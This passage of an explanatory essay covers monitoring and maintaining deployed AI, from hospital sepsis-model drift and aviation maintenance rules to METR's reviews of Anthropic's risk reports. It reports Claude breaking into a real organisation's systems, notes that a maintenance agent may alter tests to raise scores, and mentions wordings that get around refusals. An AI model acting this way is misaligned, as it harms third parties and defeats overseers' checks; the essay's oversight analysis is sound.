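- **Technology.** A routine update to the patient-record software can change the definition of a variable without anyone intending it. A more sensitive blood test can change what a detectable result means.
- **Patients.** A city hospital that buys rural clinics acquires patients unlike those in the model's training data.
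- **Behaviour.** Doctors may record a diagnosis more often after insurers begin to pay more for it. After a celebrity announces an illness, people with few or no symptoms may ask for tests.

The committee can learn of most of these from a purchasing department or an IT schedule before they affect any predictions. It would not have learned of a pandemic in advance that way, so it also needs reports from the wards.

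Mass General Brigham added a test stage before launching version 2 of a sepsis prediction model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers trained the model on about 250,000 of the hospital group's own patient visits from early 2023. From March to August 2024 the software scored every adult patient but showed the scores to nobody, so its predictions could not change the outcomes used to judge it. The researchers calculated its accuracy for each week and found no drift. Less than six months is a short test, but it gives the hospitals a baseline for judging any later decline.

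They also found that the baseline depends on the definition of sepsis. The same scores for the same 198,494 visits gave an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' care, 0.89 under the consensus definition, and 0.85 under one designed for public-health surveillance. If a hospital switched from the first definition to the last, its chart would show a steep decline in performance even though the model had not changed. The definition therefore belongs in the maintenance record, along with the model version and the threshold.

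Small hospitals are setting up committees too. Batchelder and Dale (2026) describe one at North Country Hospital in Newport, Vermont, a rural "critical access" hospital, which means it has fewer than 25 beds. They write that the committee's purpose is to make the adoption of AI safer and more transparent, not to slow it down. Such a committee can approve tools, keep records and listen to staff, but a hospital this small will not have enough cases to detect a modest decline in a tool's performance by itself.

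### Why incident reports miss a slow decline

Hospitals report faulty equipment case by case. This works when an infusion pump stops, because staff can identify the pump, the time and the patient. A model that declines gradually produces no single event to report. In the small hospital with nine sepsis cases a month, a fall in sensitivity from 60 to 50 per cent means about one more missed case each month. Staff were already missing three or four that the model had not flagged, and each new one would look like another hard diagnosis rather than a software fault.

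Incident reports are also biased towards failures that annoy people. Michigan's nurses complained within weeks when alerts surged, but it took a research study to find that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. To find missed cases, somebody has to start with the patients who became ill and check what the model predicted for them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has begun to look for ways to do this across hospitals. It has asked for views on how organisations evaluate AI devices after deployment. On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit ECRI, announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to measure how these devices perform over time in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part. The details come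 from Schabacker's remarks rather than from the FDA, and he did not give a timetable, the value of the contract or the names of any hospitals. The project has no results yet.

ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. The network can pick up sudden, visible faults, while pooled measurements could reveal a decline too small for any one hospital to notice. To pool measurements, the hospitals will have to agree on definitions, or differences like those at Mass General Brigham will obscure the changes they are looking for.

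Schabacker also urged hospitals to settle, before introducing a tool, who can override it immediately, who decides whether to suspend it across a unit, and who decides when it is safe to switch back on. Michigan's committee decided to suspend its model within a month of the hospital's first COVID-19 patient. Deciding when to restart a model deserves as much care, because the patient population may have changed during the pause.

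He also doubted that a rule requiring human review gives much protection. If clinicians only glance at X-rays that AI has already interpreted, the hospital does not know how often these reviewers catch a serious error. It could find out with a failure-finding task, by adding a few old X-rays that the AI is known to have misread to a practice session and counting how many of the errors the reviewers correct.

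## Who should do the maintenance?

A hospital committee can switch a model off, but it usually can't inspect the model's weights or make the vendor repair it. Aviation rules divide these powers among several parties and specify each party's duties to the others. Most companies that rent a language model have only a contract with their provider.

### How aviation divides the work

In the United States, the manufacturer of an airliner must supply maintenance instructions. The airline does the work or pays a repair station to do it, and is responsible under federal rules either way. A certified mechanic or repairer signs for the finished job before the aircraft flies again. The FAA approves the airline's maintenance programme and can order every operator of an aircraft type to make the same repair.

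Manufacturers, airlines and mechanics depend on one another. The manufacturer knows the design but needs airlines to report how parts fail after years of service. Airlines must report certain defects to the FAA, so a crack found by one airline can lead to inspections at all the others. An airline needs usable instructions and managers willing to ground a profitable flight. A mechanic needs training, enough time, and the freedom to refuse to sign off on work. For the tasks most critical to safety, the person who did the work is not allowed to inspect it.

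Aircraft certification is less independent than it looks, because the FAA has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the work on its behalf. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised how this had worked at Boeing.

Anyone who maintains an AI system would need access to the evidence, the knowledge to interpret it, a reason to act on it, and enough independence to report bad news. The provider, the deployer, outside specialists and regulators each have some of these.

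### What the provider can see

The provider's main advantage is scale. Suppose 1,000 companies rent the same model version and each handles 10,000 conversations a week. A fault that appears once in a million conversations would reach any one company about once in two years, and its staff would probably dismiss it as a fluke. The provider's servers would handle about ten cases a week. The provider can also examine the model's internals, and its repair reaches every customer at once.

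However, the provider may not recognise the ten cases as faults. If the appliance company's assistant quotes the old return period for a kettle, the conversation looks normal to anyone who doesn't know that the period has changed. The provider also may not be allowed to read the conversation. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and providers' privacy commitments to business customers may prevent sharing.

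Providers benefit from a reputation for reliability, but also from releasing models quickly and spending less on computing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an argument about which motive is stronger at Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, listed decisions that he thought put the business first, such as dropping the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological misuse and the delayed release of a model. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive. But neither list shows whether a provider would promptly disclose a fault that only it could see.

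### What the deployer can see

The appliance company knows its own return policy, reads the complaints and pays for the mistakes. It can decide what counts as a failure, since the standard depends on what its customers need. If something goes wrong at night, it can take the assistant offline without asking anyone. These are good reasons to make the deployer responsible for the whole system, as an airline is for its aircraft.

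A small retailer that deploys a model may have neither the engineers nor the manufacturer's manual that an airline has. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". In the hospital survey, nearly a fifth of respondents did not know whether anyone was monitoring their models, which suggests the same problem. A company also cannot monitor all of its employees' AI use, because those who have an approved tool may still put work questions to another one through a personal account.

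The company also can't repair most of what it finds in the model. It can work around a fault by changing the instructions or sending certain questions to staff, but only the provider can change the weights. A sensible division of the assistant's upkeep would look something like this:

| Task | Who does it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the return policy and other documents current | Appliance company | Word from managers before a policy changes |
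| Mark the weekly sample of conversations | Company staff who did not write the documents | Time set aside for it |
| Test each new model version and announce it | Provider | Examples of what broke last time |
| Run the company's own tests before switching | Company | Notice, and a period when both versions are available |
| Repair weaknesses in the model's refusals | Provider | Reports from deployers |
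| Send planted replies to the output filter | Company, with an outside tester once a year | New test cases that the filter's engineers have not seen |
| Stop the assistant in an emergency | A named manager on each shift | Authority to act without asking the sales department |

Reports from deployers are the weakest part of this arrangement. Nobody requires the appliance company to tell its provider about a bad answer, or the provider to warn its other 999 customers.

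### What practitioners told NIST

In April and May 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three online workshops to ask people who build, use and test AI what makes it hard to monitor after release. The first two were for 33 federal experts and for 26 people from universities, companies and civil society, and the third, for NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 participants. Rao and colleagues, who also reviewed 87 papers, published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. NIST AI 800-4 gives the total number of participants as more than 250, although these figures add up to 216.

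They sorted what they heard and read into six kinds of monitoring:

- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operations:** is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- **Security:** can attackers break it or misuse it?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it help people to flourish?

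The papers focused more on security, and the workshop participants focused more on human factors. Rao and colleagues think human factors may be relatively underexplored. Neither the papers nor the participants covered operations or compliance much.

The participants described a supply chain in which each company sees only its own part. One asked what should be reported "up vs down" the chain, and in what circumstances. According to one of the papers, a developer does not know how people use its model unless a deployer finds out and tells it. Deployers that use outside applications, in turn, cannot see what the vendor does with their data. There is no central place to report incidents, and each public database uses its own criteria. Participants were unsure where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also said that incident monitoring depends heavily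 on news coverage, which would favour dramatic failures over slow declines.

The findings on incentives help explain why so little information is shared. Participants saw few rewards for reporting an incident, and the papers mention legal exposure and trade secrets as reasons to keep quiet. Vendors have no reason to build monitoring tools unless customers will pay extra for them. Procedure can also delay well-intentioned work; one participant said that approval for a simple field study can take months. Others worried that companies would track whatever is easy to measure, or that a measure would stop being useful once it became a target.

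Participants repeatedly asked, "Who should do monitoring?", and Rao and colleagues left the question open. They also left open who should fix the problems that monitoring finds, how to reduce the burden on users, and how to make outside evaluations, which are often one-off, continuous. The document records opinions, and its quotations come from anonymous remarks in the hosts' notes, so it shows what worries practitioners but not how common each problem is.

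Responsibilities were still unsettled in 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May 2026 event, with more than 400 participants, on attacks against AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. The future work it lists includes clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

### Can an outside inspector do better?

An outside specialist could have knowledge that most deployers lack and independence that a provider can't have. The most informative public trial is METR's inspection of Anthropic, which publishes reports in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The stakes are much higher there than with an ordinary wrong answer, but METR has the same problem any outside inspector would have, which is that most of the evidence belongs to the company under inspection.

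In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR did not accept Anthropic's evidence, which came partly from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An inspector who could only check the company's reasoning would have had to reject the conclusion.

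In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* whether models might act against their developers' intentions when the stakes are high. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and training, and found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

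A verdict that a model is safe mostly because it is weak soon goes out of date, so inspectors have to repeat the inspection whenever a more capable version arrives.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. It has since offered better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees and would publish their findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

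More access produced more evidence, but readers could not see much of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say how far they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence exists but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says that much of that evidence could be interpreted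 in several ways.

Preparing for an inspection can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering records to send to METR noticed a set that their own search had missed. Those records contained a fourth case in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems.

### Independence, numbers and standards

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues unequivocally that it is not. The most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. A lesser objection is to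 Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges considers this seriously misleading, since Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

Gyges wrote in September, before the autumn reviews, which weaken part of the argument. METR's staff called a report inadequate while Anthropic still had a veto, and later told readers how much the company had redacted. These actions are better evidence of METR's independence than a declaration of interests. They don't answer Gyges's point about authority, because METR can publish a criticism but cannot order a repair or stop a release.

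According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check. A government inspector would have the same problem. An aircraft inspector can compare a crack with a published limit, but an inspector without such a limit has to rely on judgement. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that others can develop the standards. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

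Ordinary deployments are much easier to inspect, because the deployer has already set measurable standards. Suppose the appliance company's staff mark 190 of the week's 200 answers as right, which just meets the 95 per cent standard. An outside tester then marks the same answers without seeing the staff's marks and finds only 180 right. Reviewing the ten disputed answers would show whether the staff have become lenient or the tester has misunderstood the warranty terms. The tester needs no access to the model's weights, and one day's work a quarter might be enough. The company is still paying its own inspector, so someone outside the department that runs the assistant should choose the tester and receive the results.

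### What current rules require

A government can compel a company to open its records, and the company can't end the oversight. The government can also collect reports from competitors who would never share them with each other. These are strong reasons to give regulators the final say, but they don't make regulators good at daily maintenance. Their staff would rarely know more about a shop's return policy than the provider does, and their rules take years to write. Rao and colleagues cite a paper warning that AI standards written today may be insufficient within a year.

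The EU's AI Act comes closest to aviation's division of labour. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and keep logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone has died.

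These duties connect what the provider knows with what the deployer observes, and most private contracts do not. They aren't in force yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. For an ordinary shopping assistant, which belongs to neither group, the Act mainly requires that customers know they are dealing with AI.

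Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker of a medical device can ask the FDA to approve changes to its model in advance, including retraining. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves it, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain an X-ray model on images from new scanners and release the result only if it misses no more fractures than before.

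This resembles an approved maintenance programme, because the regulator judges the procedure in advance instead of judging every repair. It works best for foreseeable changes. It covers what the manufacturer does to the device, but not the slow decline of an unchanged model in one hospital, which the FDA's contract with ECRI may help to measure.

Banks have the longest experience of checking models they did not build. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who were not responsible for the model and could get it changed. The agencies wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The guidance also covered purchased models, so a bank had to test a vendor's product on its own customers and plan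 for the vendor withdrawing it.

In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced the 2011 text with revised guidance, SR 26-2, which keeps the general approach but excludes generative AI and AI agents. The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not the chatbot that explains the score.

The appliance company has to rely on its contract with the provider for most of the protection that a regulation would give. The contract should require the provider to announce changes to the serving software as well as the model, let the company go back to the previous version for a few weeks, name a contact who answers fault reports, and tell the company about serious faults that other customers find. A small company has little power to negotiate such terms with a large provider, which is probably the best argument for setting a few of them by law, even for systems that nobody would call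 high-risk.

### Models that nobody has to service

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. If a company runs such a model on its own computers instead of renting access to one, no provider can retire the model or change its servers without warning. Specialists can also examine the model's internals and repair them, and if the original developer loses interest, another can take over the maintenance.

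But nobody has to take over the maintenance of an open-weight model. The developer may have no contract with the people who downloaded the weights and no list of them. One participant told Rao and colleagues that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If researchers discover a wording that gets around the model's refusals, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies will keep running until each owner replaces them. Some owners will have fine-tuned the model, so the correction may not work on their versions. Others may have removed the safeguards deliberately and would not want to repair the weakness.

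When an aircraft outlives its manufacturer, the FAA can still order inspections, and it has a register of who owns each aircraft. Downloaded models have no such register, and a compulsory one would be hard to enforce because copying a file creates no official record. A voluntary mailing list would be cheaper and would reach the owners who want to maintain their models.

A company that downloads a model has to do much of the provider's maintenance as well as its own. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system on downloaded weights and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider and takes on the provider's monitoring duties. A company without the staff for this can pay a hosting firm to run the model, apply corrections and test each one. This brings back some of the dependence the company wanted to avoid, but it can take the same weights to another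 hosting firm if the first one closes.

### AI agents as maintenance workers

Much of this work is repetitive, and some of it is too large for people to do. Most of it will never happen if it depends on people reading everything. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then read those. A person who spent one minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. Agents can also draft corrections to documents, write new test cases and look for the cause of a fault overnight.

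The same case shows the weakness of relying on agents. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had also used an AI agent, and it missed the fourth incident. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to estimate how often the search misses one. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Planting a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate.

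An agent that maintains an AI assistant may share its faults if both run on the same model. If the agent's task is to raise the assistant's test score, it may find it easier to change the test than to improve the assistant. Aviation's rule against inspecting one's own work is useful here. The agent that edits the company's documents should not be able to edit the tests, and a different model or a person should check the result.

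A person still has to sign for the work and take responsibility for it. A mechanic who signs for work that nobody did can lose a licence and a career, and an agent has neither. But a person's approval means little if there is too much to review. If an agent proposes 120 changes a day and a manager has an hour to review them, each gets 30 seconds, and the manager will soon approve them unread. The company would do better to let the agent correct spelling and remove expired discounts by itself, with staff checking a random sample each week. The manager could then spend the hour on the three or four changes that affect the output filter, the gas rule or customers' data.
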